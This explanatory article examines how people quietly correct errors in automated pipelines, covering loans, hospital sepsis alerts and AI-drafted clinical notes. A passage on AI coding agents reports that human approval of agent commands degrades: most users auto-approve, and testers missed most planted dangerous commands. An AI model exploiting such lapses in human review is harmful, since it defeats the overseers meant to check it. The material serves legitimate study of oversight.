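# Where human judgement absorbs errors in automated decision pipelines

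## What does it mean for people to absorb the errors of an automated pipeline?

A decision pipeline is a sequence of automated and human steps that turns a case, such as an insurance claim, a loan application or a patient record, into a decision. For a parking fine, for example, a camera reads a number plate, software looks up the registered keeper, a rule sets the amount, and a clerk approves the letter. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public offices run many such pipelines, and people work at many of the steps. Some have formal power to approve or refuse. Others only process the case, and when they notice a software error, they correct it and pass the case on.

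People absorb an automated pipeline's error when they correct it or work around it so that it does no harm downstream, without fixing its cause. The final decision then looks the same as one the software got right by itself, so an organisation that looks only at final decisions can credit the software with accuracy that came from its staff.

A few more terms are necessary to describe how this happens.

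| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error | An input, output or consequence of a step that is wrong for the case in hand | A pharmacy's printer puts the wrong dose on a label |
| Check | A step at which a person could notice an error and stop it | The pharmacist looks over the label before handing over the box |
| Correction | Any human change that puts right an input, an output or a consequence of an automated step | A shop assistant removes an item that the self-checkout till charged twice |
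| Override | A person decides against the system's recommendation at a point meant for that | Someone opens the junk mail folder and presses "not spam" |
| Workaround | A departure from the prescribed procedure that gets the work done despite a fault or misfit in the system | A booking form insists on a domestic postcode, so the receptionist enters the hotel's own for a foreign guest |
| Repair work | The continuing human effort that makes a technical system fit the organisation in which it runs | A school secretary re-enters the term dates every year because the room-booking software assumes a full calendar year |
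| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a system's wrong output, or to miss what it failed to flag | A writer rereads only the underlined words and sends a letter with "form" where "from" should be |

None of these terms implies success. A check exists wherever somebody could have noticed an error, even if the pharmacist is tired and doesn't look. An override can be a mistake, as when someone rescues a fraudulent email from the junk folder. A workaround can introduce a new error, and the hotel's database now lists the hotel as the guest's home address. As for automation bias, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call the automatic acceptance of AI output the dominant way in which teams of people and AI fail.

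### A loan application in five steps

In an invented case, a dental nurse named Ruth O'Dowd asks her bank for £9,000 to mend a roof. Her application passes through five steps, and something small goes wrong at each.

1. Document reading. Software extracts the figures from a scan of her payslip. A crease runs across the page, and the software records her monthly pay as £240 instead of £2,140. An intake clerk finds that figure odd for a full-time nurse, opens the image and types the right one.
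2. Data matching. Software searches for her file at a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing records. The bureau stores her surname without the apostrophe, so the search finds nothing and she appears to have no credit history. A second clerk has met this before, retypes the name as ODOWD, and the file comes up.
3. Scoring. A statistical model estimates how likely she is to repay, and its output is a recommendation to refuse, mostly because she has been with her employer for three months. In fact the dental practice changed owners, and she has worked in the same surgery for eleven years. A credit analyst finds the letter that explains this, enters an override and picks a reason from a menu.
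4. Policy rules. Certain fixed rules apply whatever the score. One of them blocks anyone who has a second application open. O'Dowd has two, because the bank's website froze and she pressed the button again. A caseworker phones her and withdraws the duplicate.
5. Final approval and booking. A lending manager reads the summary and approves the loan. The booking software then enters it in the bank's ledger and schedules the first instalment twice. Next morning somebody in operations compares the ledger with the contract and cancels one of the two before any money leaves her account.

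O'Dowd gets the loan she qualified for. Five people made corrections, which took perhaps a quarter of an hour in total, but the lending manager, who holds the formal power to approve, made none. The retyped surname was a workaround, and the analyst's decision was an override. The intake clerk changed an output of the first step before the next step used it, and the operations clerk caught a consequence after the decision had gone through.

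All of these errors hurt the applicant, so she has a reason to complain if the staff miss one. If the software had instead recorded her pay as £21,400, she might well have said nothing, and only the bank's staff could have caught the error.

### Absorbing an error and removing its cause

The next applicant with an apostrophe in her name will run into the same failed search. To prevent that, a developer would have to change how the matching software treats punctuation, test the change and release it, whereas the clerk can retype the name in twenty seconds. The clerk is right to retype O'Dowd's name and move on, and a fault that turns up once a year may never justify the work of removing it, so absorbing the error isn't negligent. But nobody can compare the time spent retyping with the time needed for a fix unless somebody counts how often the clerk retypes a name, and the clerk has no particular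 reason to count.

In *The Articulation of Project Work*, the sociologist Anselm Strauss (1988) wrote that when something minor upsets a plan, people usually "make do" first to get the task done, and may think through a new arrangement later. If making do works well enough, the pressure to rethink the arrangement goes away.

Even a change to the system may leave the cause of an error in place. *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems* (Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, 2025) introduces a set of studies of public-sector software and uses earlier scholars' distinction between repair that maintains an existing order and repair that transforms it. In one of the studies, Kevin Carillon describes "patching" at a public broadcaster, where staff got the recommender system running again after each breakdown but deliberately avoided the underlying problem. Patching acts on the system, but like absorption, which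 acts on a single case, it does not remove the cause.

Even simple automation can involve a lot of human work, as a Finnish example shows. For *Frictions in Automating Routine Data Work*, Alastalo and Lehto (2025) followed a healthcare data team for two and a half years, sitting in on more than seventy of its weekly meetings and interviewing thirteen people. The organisation had bought a software robot, a program that carries out routine office steps by fixed rules, without machine learning. A checklist scanned the patient records every day for missing or wrong entries. Every Sunday the robot emailed the staff responsible with their number of errors and a request to correct them.

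The robot's reminder emails could not include a link to the faulty entry, because the organisation read data protection law as barring an outside supplier's robot from handling personal data. Recipients had to look themselves up in the checklist and then find the entry in the patient system. When they got lost, they wrote to the data team or to experienced colleagues known as main users, one of whom described the job as being the robot's robot. When the robot stalled, people sent the emails themselves. This repair work kept the reminders going, but the number of errors did not fall significantly, even after the team reworded the message. Some errors could not be fixed because national guidelines did not let colleagues correct an entry on a clinician's behalf, and some temporary doctors had left by the time their mistakes appeared on the checklist.

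This was one robot with a minor task. Patient care did not depend on it, and once, while the team's supervisor was on holiday, it stood broken for weeks before anybody noticed. The study doesn't show how common such arrangements are, but it closely documents an automated step that ran only because people kept helping it, in an organisation whose managers were partly unaware of the help.

### Articulation work and invisible work

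Much of what O'Dowd's caseworker and the Finnish main users do is what Strauss called articulation work, which means fitting tasks and sequences of tasks together so that the whole keeps flowing. Explicit articulation work is done by people whose assigned job is to coordinate. Implicit articulation work falls to people such as the secretaries on research projects, whom colleagues consider invaluable but seldom celebrate. The caseworker who thinks of picking up the phone is doing implicit articulation work, while the credit analyst's use of an override menu is close to the explicit kind.

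Articulation work is a much broader idea than error absorption, since it also includes arranging cover for a colleague's holiday. Strauss also built his scheme for projects, such as mountain expeditions and research programmes, and wrote that continuing lines of work probably needed a different model. A loan office is a continuing line of work, so the scheme may not fit it well. Two of his observations still apply. Unplanned events arise even for experienced teams doing familiar work, and everyone at every level does some of the work of fitting tasks together.

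Managers see little of this work, and *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (Star and Strauss, 1999) offers an explanation. It argues that no work is inherently visible or invisible, because people see work through indicators, such as a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and these differ from one setting to another. It describes domestic workers whom the household treats as non-persons, and background work that goes unnoticed. *A Web on the Wind*, the introduction to the same journal issue, gives nurses as an example of such background work and adds that visibility depends on one's position in the organisation. Talking About Organizations, a podcast on organisation research, sorts Star and Strauss's cases by what is hidden: the worker, the product of the work, or both.

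In O'Dowd's bank, the indicators are likely to be the number of applications completed, the time each one took and the number of overrides. When the intake clerk corrects a misread payslip, the salary field shows £2,140, exactly as it would if the payslip had been read correctly, so the correction is invisible even though the clerk is in plain view all day. The Finnish case also shows that people's view of the work depends on their position. Alastalo and Lehto found that the data team doubted the robot had helped, while their supervisor thought it had met expectations rather well, partly because it got people talking about record-keeping.

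### Bainbridge's ironies

The third older idea concerns which cases are left to people once the routine ones are automated. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants, with examples from the flight deck, where computers had taken over routine control and a human operator stood by. She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which were not chosen to make a sensible job for a person.

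The operator of an automated plant has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, and an understanding of the process, which people develop only by using it and seeing what happens. It also requires a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes early to form one, but an operator who must act at once in an emergency does not have that time. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

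Watching the system is no easier. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Even an attentive operator cannot verify in real time that a computer is following its rules if it is there because it decides faster and on more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, in an area where the designers thought human judgement inadequate.

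I think most readers of Bainbridge would say her argument applies only partly to a loan office, because the conditions differ. A credit analyst has minutes or hours where a plant operator may have seconds, and Bainbridge herself considered people impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. She also noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. An intake clerk who sees thirty misread payslips a day gets similar practice. Her argument applies most strongly to steps where the software seldom fails, because the clerk has little reason to look for failures and little experience of what they look like. When a step improves from thirty misreadings a day to one a month, the clerk loses both the practice and much of the reason to look. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, examined case studies from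 three technology-dependent fields to find where the ironies persisted.

She also noted that an automatic controller that keeps compensating for a developing fault can "camouflage" it, because the readings stay normal until the fault is past controlling. In O'Dowd's bank, the staff do the compensating instead of a machine, but the fault is still hidden from anyone who watches only the results. The document reader could misread more payslips every month, and the approved loans would show no change for as long as the intake clerk kept up.

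The designer in Bainbridge's paper wanted to remove the unreliable human from the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response to her paper, argues against treating variation in how people perform as a liability to be controlled through training, procedures, design and automation, because few of those solutions would work without that variation. The second clerk's trick with the apostrophe is an example of useful variation. Unfortunately, the same freedom also leaves room for typing slips, and a rule strict enough to prevent them would probably forbid the trick.

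### What "a human in the loop" leaves out

Organisations often say a pipeline has "a human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews an automated decision, or can stop it, before it takes effect. At O'Dowd's bank, that person is the lending manager. The description is true, but an outsider who relied on it would not know about the other five people who handled her application.

The manager had little or no chance of catching some of these errors. The summary on the manager's screen shows a salary, a credit history, a score with an override beside it and a clean result from the policy rules. A salary of £240 might have stood out. But if the matching software had attached the file of a different R. O'Dowd, who had an ordinary record of loans repaid on time, nothing on the screen would have looked wrong. The manager would have had almost no chance of noticing, while the second clerk, who had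 both addresses open, would have had some chance. The manager could not have caught the double instalment, because it did not exist until after the approval.

For the same reason, it is hard to interpret a manager's approval of nearly every file. The software may be very good, the staff at the earlier steps may be catching its errors, or the manager may have stopped looking. If the bank cut the intake clerk's job, it could still truthfully report having a human in the loop, even though more misread salaries would reach the manager's screen.

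## Where does human judgement move when a decision is automated?

When software takes over a decision, the people who used to make it lose part of their work, and other people usually gain some. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, an influential account from Dutch public administration, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argue that discretion moves from front-line officials to the people who design the software. Discretion here means the freedom to choose how a rule applies to a particular person.

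The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrat" for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial freedom in granting benefits or imposing penalties. The Dutch student grants office once employed such officials. They knew most of their applicants, estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned a student's dean to ask how the studies were going. They could also decide that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

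Computers arrived in the mid-1960s and at first only stored data and printed the official's decision. As they took over more tasks, the office had to turn more of its assessment into formal rules. In the next stage, which Bovens and Zouridis call a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still deal with citizens, but they fill in fixed templates, and programmed decision trees leave them little to decide. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software makes nearly all the decisions, and system analysts and software designers become the key actors. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) later applied the same description to organisations that use data science.

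The thesis is about discretion, but a person can correct an error with hardly any discretion. For example, the clerk who retyped Ruth O'Dowd's misread salary had no say over the bank's lending rules. Finding where judgement goes therefore requires asking, at each point in the pipeline, who could notice an error and what that person could do about it.

| Place | Who does the work | What they can see | What they can do |
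| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the model | People who enter, check and label data | The document or person behind the record | Change an entry, if the rules allow it |
| In the design | Analysts, developers and managers | Totals and test cases, seldom a live case | Change the outcome for every later case |
| At the output | Caseworkers, professionals, users of AI agents | The recommendation and whatever the screen shows with it | Accept, edit, override or stop |
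| After the decision | Reconciliation and complaints staff | The consequence and the stored file | Put right one case |
| Outside the organisation | Applicants, patients, customers | Their own circumstances, seldom the rule | Contest the decision and wait |
| Nowhere, because the step is gone | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |

### Before the model

In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) argue that discretion gathers wherever people remain uncertain how an algorithm will work in practice, rather than simply moving up to the designers. They also argue that it concentrates more tightly in those places as automation spreads. They draw an analogy with a French state-owned industrial monopoly that the sociologist Michel Crozier described in his 1964 book on bureaucracy. Rules governed almost everything in its factories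 except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave them leverage that no rule had granted.

Virginia Eubanks documented a system for allocating housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. One algorithm scored and ranked applicants from a standard survey, and another matched them with vacant homes. Neither allowed for a caseworker's opinion, but someone still had to ask the survey questions and record the answers. Agencies did this differently, and data collectors judged the same applicant differently depending on the applicant's attitude and the collector's own ideas of how the system should work. Collectors had no formal power over housing, but their entries affected who got it. They can absorb errors by noticing when an applicant has misunderstood a question, but they can also introduce errors if they dislike the applicant, and the ranking software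 processes both kinds of entry in the same way.

Human judgement also moves into labelling, where it is even less visible. Developers build a predictive model from past cases, each labelled with the outcome the model should predict. For a credit model, somebody has to decide whether a borrower who fell four months behind and then paid in full counts as a default. That person works from old files, without seeing any applicants, but the choice affects everyone the model later scores.

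The robot that emailed Finnish healthcare staff about faulty patient records also worked at this early point, since it automated one small phase of data validation. Alastalo and Lehto trace its problems to four sources of friction, their term for persistent resistance that a single repair can't remove.

- Technical failures. Mail-server certificates caused problems, the robot sometimes misread the checklist of errors, and messages got stuck in the outbox until somebody released them by hand.
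- Legislation and national guidelines. These were why the emails had no link to the faulty entry and why colleagues could not correct it themselves.
- Austerity. The organisation could have built its own robot, with the link, but it was saving its money and staff for a new patient information system. It kept the old robot because it had already paid for it.
- Organisational complexity and hierarchy. Doctors ranked far above the data team, and an email from a robot had no authority over them. According to one main user, a supervisor of doctors refused to correct errors because he didn't know how, didn't want to learn and had no time.

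People kept helping the robot long after its early breakdowns. It had no alarm to report a failure, so the data team's supervisor had to check by hand whether it was running. When it stopped, somebody had to answer the staff who wrote in to ask where their emails were. In one area, the main users kept sending out their own monthly error lists because they had suspected from the start that staff would ignore a robot. The supervisor once wrote a stern letter in the robot's name, after asking two top managers for approval. Management eventually decided that line managers should make staff correct their errors, but the supervisor admitted in an interview that line managers had no time for this and that the main users did it in practice.

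The Finnish case only partly fits Crozier's theory. The leftover work fell to the people who knew how to handle it, but they gained little power from it. Crozier's maintenance workers had leverage because a broken machine held up production. A missing diagnosis code could cost the Finnish organisation funding, but it did not immediately interrupt work, and managers had tolerated such gaps for decades. Alastalo and Lehto suspect that the robot would have been given higher priority if patient safety had depended on it.

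### In the design

Thresholds show the extent of the power that Bovens and Zouridis attribute to designers. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants from 0 to 100. The bank refuses anyone below 40, approves anyone above 60 and sends the rest to an analyst. If 2,000 of its 10,000 applications a year fall in the middle band, analysts have a chance to correct errors in those 2,000. A manager who narrows the band to between 45 and 55 might halve that number without reviewing any applications. Under either setting, a misread payslip that lowers an applicant's score from 50 to 20 leads to automatic refusal, so analysts never see errors large enough to push a score out of the band.

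It is hard to hold anyone to account for the choice of a threshold. Bovens and Zouridis list the controls that Dutch law and administration had built up around front-line officials, including a superior's signature, legal review before a decision took effect, objection procedures and access to the courts. Most of these controls apply to one decision at a time, whereas a threshold settles thousands of cases and nobody signs it in any of them. Bovens and Zouridis ask how to control the discretion of system designers and guarantee fairness in difficult cases.

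Before automation, an unusual application went up to a higher-ranking official, who could consider something the rules had not foreseen. In an automated pipeline, a designer has to foresee that an exception might arise and provide a route for it. Pääkkönen and colleagues point out that the kind of algorithm they study cannot reflect on a new feature of a case at the moment of decision. Developers can retrain or modify it afterwards, but that helps later applicants rather than the current one.

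The designers may also be several groups that cannot act without each other. In Finland, the data team and its IT colleagues built the checklist that defined what counted as an error. But the data team could not change the wording of the robot's email itself, so it drafted a new text and sent it to an outside company to code.

### At the output

The person who receives a recommendation has the most recognised form of power over it, but the extent of that power depends on the person's standing. American judges receive software scores predicting whether a defendant will offend again. Angèle Christin's study, which Pääkkönen and colleagues cite as another example, found that judges ignored, manipulated and openly criticised these scores. Judges can do this because courts already treat them as the legitimate decision-makers and have no tradition of accepting an algorithm's output as evidence.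 A doctor who dismisses a computer's warning has some of the same protection, while a bank analyst who has to pick an override reason from a menu has less.

Few studies follow an error from the person who made it to the person who fixed it. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) did so in a physics laboratory in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*. One scientist worked with a team of AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks over many steps and operate other software. A lead agent passed instructions to four specialised agents, which ran the X-ray instrument, analysed the images, chose where to measure next and drew the plots. The team used the instrument for more than fifty active hours across three sessions and kept every message.

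An audit of those messages found 392 corrections. The scientist introduced 21 of the errors and was the first to notice 57, but is recorded as fixing only one. The lead agent introduced 190 errors and was the first to notice 176. Depending on the session, 59 to 68% of the corrections involved two or more participants in introducing, noticing or fixing the error. One participant did all three in only 7 to 13%.

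The scientist often noticed errors by looking at plots. In one case the lead agent had checked a setting and confirmed that the instrument could move in steps as small as 0.01 millimetres, but the setting had no effect. The scientist saw on a map that the measured points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid, and one of the agents then corrected the code. In the third session the scientist was the first to notice 26% of the specialised agents' errors, up from 12% in each of the first two.

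The "participants" are mostly software, and 40 to 55% of the corrections involved at least two agents. Depending on the session, about a third or more of the corrections required only a changed belief, such as one about a setting or a result, and no repair. A language model classified the messages, and human annotators who rechecked samples confirmed between 62 and 86% of the chains of events they examined. The study covers one scientist at one instrument, and its count can't include errors that nobody noticed. But it distinguishes noticing an error from fixing it, which ordinary records of overrides usually don't.

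The X-ray team ran on Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, which has published data on how people supervise it. Users can approve each action beforehand or let the agent run and interrupt it. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a summary of Anthropic's February 2026 findings, reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often and also interrupt more often. According to jc-aiwiki, automatic approval rises from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among people with 750 or more sessions, while the rate of interruption rises from 5% to about 9%. So as people get used to the agent, some of them stop approving each step and watch it work.

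Part of that change may have little to do with trust. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that the default setting made users approve every action, so some of the rise may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports from Anthropic's figures that users approved 97% of requests to run a single command but rejected 39% of the agent's plans for a whole piece of work. By June, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. In Bovens and Zouridis's terms, these users had become their own system designers and had moved their judgement from individual cases to rules.

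An approval rate of 97% could mean that reviewers were careless or that most of the commands were harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a more direct test. In each of 1,053 testers' sessions, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated screening program blocked 89% of the same commands, and adding the testers' decisions would have stopped only six more.

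Anthropic cited these results when it made the screening program the default for many customers in August 2026, so it had an interest in how they came out. The testers also worked in isolated environments, where a bad command could not destroy their own files. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The result applies to people who approve a long run of similar requests. It is weak evidence about a caseworker who handles twenty files a day and has the documents open.

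### After the decision

Once a decision has taken effect, staff can compare what happened with what should have happened. In finance, much of this is reconciliation, which means comparing two records that should agree. The operations clerk at O'Dowd's bank found the double instalment this way, but could not see why the booking software had scheduled two.

Complaints staff can reopen the decision. Dutch law obliges public agencies to consider objections, and Bovens and Zouridis describe the administrative courts as easy to reach, partly because citizens don't need a lawyer. But the official who handles an objection usually starts with the stored file. If a data collector in Los Angeles recorded an applicant's answer wrongly, recalculating the score from the file won't reveal the error. The official would have to ask the applicant the questions again. Pääkkönen and colleagues warn that a complaints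 process designed to catch rigid algorithms can miss errors caused by unrecognised human discretion. They suggest, as an untested idea, recording who entered the data so that an analyst could look for systematic differences between collectors.

### Outside the organisation

Some of the judgement ends up with people whom the organisation doesn't employ. On crowdwork platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, clients post small tasks and software assesses the answers. The software may reject good work because it differs from the expected solution in some irrelevant way. A factory foreman could once have let such work pass. Platform workers can't override the software, so they ask one another through private channels which solutions get accepted and which clients are reliable. Pääkkönen and colleagues take this case from Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, who argue that the platforms have shifted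 the burden of matching workers to tasks onto the workers and clients.

Patients and customers are in a similar position. O'Dowd knows better than anyone at the bank that she has worked in the same surgery for eleven years, but she doesn't know that the model counted only three months. She can contest a refusal, as a patient can appeal a rejected insurance claim, but the decision stands until someone at the bank agrees with her. She also has to suspect an error and have the time to pursue it. Pääkkönen and colleagues note that uneven knowledge of how a system works can itself bias outcomes, since people who understand the algorithm can adapt to it and others can't.

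### When the step disappears

Sometimes nobody takes over the judgement. When the Dutch grants office removed its officials' discretion, an official could no longer judge applicants by their cars. But an official who phoned the dean might also have learned that a form was wrong or out of date. Software that works only from the form can't make that check, and nobody else will unless a designer assigns it to them. The loss may not show up in any budget, because phoning the dean was never a separate step in the procedure.

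Users can remove the approval step themselves. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, people started a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with approval requests switched off. They could still watch and interrupt, but nobody had to judge a command before it ran.

An error can also remain because the person with the authority to correct it has left. The Finnish temporary doctors lost access to the patient system when they left, so their faulty entries stayed wrong, even though the data team could see them in the checklist every day.

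## What do clinicians correct, and how?

Clinicians can correct hospital software by dismissing its alerts or rewriting its drafts. When a record system scatters the information they need, they have to search for it. Researchers have studied this work in an emergency department in North Carolina, clinics in California, a Dutch university hospital and the public health service around Helsinki.

### Sepsis Watch: from model to nurse to doctor

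Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure, and is the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States. It has no single agreed definition, and experts who review the same cases often disagree about which patients have it. Duke University's health system built Sepsis Watch, a machine learning tool that uses health records to estimate an emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis.

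Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe how the hospital put the tool into use. They belonged to the team that developed and evaluated it, so they had an interest in its success, but they also draw on interviews and observations by an anthropologist with separate funding. An earlier warning system at the hospital had shown staff pop-ups, more than a hundred a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of them. For the new tool, the designers put a nurse between the software and the doctor.

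1. Scoring. Every hour the model gives each patient a risk score, and an iPad app shows patients above 60% in red. Every five minutes a separate test looks for patients who already meet the criteria for sepsis, and the app shows them in black.
2. Review. A rapid response nurse watches the app. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the model, these nurses already had experience with patients whose condition was getting worse.
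3. Phone call. The nurse calls the attending physician, the doctor responsible for the patient, about everyone in red or black.
4. Decision. The doctor decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. The nurse then moves the patient to a page called Treatment or to one called Screened, and may do so only after the call.
5. Follow-up. The nurse uses the app to track the treatment until it is complete.

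At the 60% threshold, the model had a positive predictive value of 20%, so someone had to dismiss about four false alerts for every true case shown in red. The team had chosen the threshold after several rounds of chart review, so it expected false alerts as a trade-off for finding cases early. Scores that are too low are harder to correct, because no red card appears and the nurse has no reason to call until the patient meets the criteria and appears in black.

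The nurses had to call about every flagged patient and had no authority to diagnose sepsis. The model's scores came without explanations, and the emergency doctors didn't see the app. A doctor who heard that a patient was at high risk would naturally ask why, so the nurses began opening the patient's chart before they called, to be able to present the full clinical picture. One interviewee described this as "due diligence". The designers had not planned this step, and Sendak and colleagues credit it with helping the tool fit into clinical practice. They also suspect that staff trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted later.

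*Repairing Innovation* (Royer, 2020) summarises a longer study of Sepsis Watch by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins. The nurses needed some skill to make the calls, because they had never seen the patients and were raising possible diagnoses with senior doctors, which reversed the usual order. Some emergency doctors did not consider sepsis a priority for their department and complained that the calls limited their discretion. The nurses had to find ways to get doctors to follow up without annoying them. Data & Society, the institute that published the study, attributes most of this repair work to the nurses and describes it as often hidden and undervalued.

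After the call, the nurses caught steps that staff had missed as well as software errors. Clinicians had told the designers that most failures in treating sepsis came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses. American hospitals must report on a treatment protocol that involves dozens of steps within six hours, and a busy department can easily miss one. A nurse who tracks each step can notice the omission.

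All this makes it hard to tell how much the model contributed. Hospital managers said that Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved care. Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the improvement came more from the calls, which kept sepsis fresh in doctors' minds, than from the alerts. To find out, a hospital would have to compare calls prompted by the model with calls prompted by a much simpler method, such as a fixed rule about temperature and pulse. If both worked equally well, much of the improvement would be due to the nurses.

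### What an edit to a draft note means

Ambient AI records the conversation between patient and clinician and drafts sections of the medical note, which the clinician edits and files. The clinician can make many small corrections to the draft, whereas a doctor using Sepsis Watch accepts or rejects a score.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI drafts with final notes at the University of California, Irvine. The sample was 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, written with two commercial products between September 2024 and August 2025. A note can contain several drafted sections, so the sample contained 314 pairs of draft and final text.

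A program first compared the draft and final versions of each section word by word and listed the insertions, deletions and replacements. If a draft mentioned "pain in the left knee" and the final note had "pain in the right knee at night", the program would record one replacement ("left" with "right") and one insertion ("at night"). Across the sample it found 1,804 changes: 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions.

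Counts of this kind are a poor measure of importance, because turning a paragraph into a list can produce dozens of changes while swapping "left" for "right" produces one. The researchers therefore grouped the changes into 713 edit units, each the smallest run of sentences that contained a whole change. Eight coders labelled the units by what the edit changed. The percentages below are shares of these 713 units and add up to more than 100 because a unit could have several labels.

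| What the edit touched | Share of edit units | Example from the coding guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedures, tests and lab orders | 40.0% | "EEG not done" deleted |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" became "Cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "Keppra one pump BID" became "Keppra 500 mg BID" |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% | "epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% | "right arm" became "R arm" |
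| Degree of certainty | 4.1% | "due to" became "likely due to" |

Other labels covered medical history, social circumstances, personal details, the choice between lay and medical words, and politeness. The coders' agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the overall pattern that clinicians changed clinical content far more often than style.

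The Keppra edit looks like it corrects an error, because Keppra is an epilepsy drug, BID means twice a day, and "one pump" is not a usable dose. The change to "R arm" is a matter of habit. Many other edits could be either. "Refractory focal epilepsy" is more precise than "epilepsy", but the draft wasn't false. "Likely due to" may correct an overstatement in the draft or reflect the doctor's caution.

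Clinicians also added information that the software could hardly have picked up from the conversation. For example, a hand surgeon replaced general remarks with measurements for individual fingers. Other clinicians deleted details of the patient's social life, which may have been accurate but made the note longer.

A draft can match the conversation and still be wrong for the medical record. One clinician changed "a disintegrating disc" to "a bulging disc", which the researchers counted as replacing lay language with medical terminology. But if the patient said "disintegrating" and the scan showed a bulge, the software transcribed the word correctly and the clinician kept a false description out of the record.

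Guo and colleagues could not settle such cases because they had neither the audio nor the clinicians' reasons. They also did not check whether the final notes were correct, so their study can't show whether edits introduced errors or unedited sentences contained them. Experiments that plant known errors in drafts could measure how many get through. The sample also included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how often they file a draft unchanged.

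Some edits do point to a cause that a developer could remove. Clinicians corrected misspelled patient names, although the hospital's records already held the right spelling. According to Guo and colleagues, most ambient tools cannot check the spelling because they have no direct access to the patient's chart. The clinicians who retype these names are doing the same job as the clerk who searched for ODOWD, and the next draft may well contain the same mistake.

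### Replies to patients

Patients increasingly message their doctors through the hospital's website, and some hospitals now use a language model to draft the replies. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at the university hospital in Groningen for 16 weeks in 2024. The clinician saw the patient's message next to a draft and could start from the draft or from a blank reply. The software did not let anyone send a draft without reviewing it first.

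The clinicians sent 919 replies and started 529 of them (58%) from the draft. But only 227 of those, about a quarter of all replies, had a word match of 10% or more with the draft. In the other 302, the clinician had deleted or rewritten almost everything, and some may have clicked the wrong button. Where clinicians did use the draft, the median overlap was 86% on one of the two measures.

In one published example, a patient who had recently had norovirus was due to send in a stool sample. The draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The clinician wrote that the virus was contagious for three weeks, recommended sending the sample four weeks after the infection, explained what would happen if the value was high, and added some sympathy. A word comparison counts this as heavy editing, but it doesn't show whether three weeks was an error or four was just a safer choice.

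Another reason not to count every rewritten reply as a software failure is that the hospital had instructed the model not to give medical advice, in order to comply with European rules on medical devices. Patients often ask for such advice, so clinicians had to supply it themselves.

The record system's audit log, which stores the time of each action, showed how the work changed. The figures below are medians.

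| Stage | Blank reply | Draft with at least 10% match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From last opening the message to starting the reply | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
| From starting the reply to sending it | 88 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |

Clinicians who used the draft spent less time writing but took longer to begin, presumably because they had a second text to read and check. The difference in total time was not statistically significant.

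Use also varied a lot by specialty. Neurologists started 95% of their replies from the draft and oncologists 21%, although every specialty had the same prompts (the instructions given to the model). Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues did not ask clinicians for their reasons, but they suggest that prompts written for each specialty could reduce the editing. During early testing, the model had rendered "hearing loss" in Dutch as "no ears". The team changed the prompts to deal with such mistakes, which clinicians would otherwise have had to correct one reply at a time.

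American hospitals report lower use. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of them in working record systems, and average use in the pilots was no higher than 20%. In one pilot, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. In another, doctors kept the pleasantries but changed the substance. Reviewers may have to catch dangerous drafts, since about 7% of those in a simulated oncology study posed a risk of severe harm or death.

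The Dutch clinicians had all completed an online course to get access, which probably selected for people interested in the tool. Their 58% figure also counts clicks. If it counted only replies that kept a meaningful part of the draft, it would be about 25%, much closer to the figures from the American pilots.

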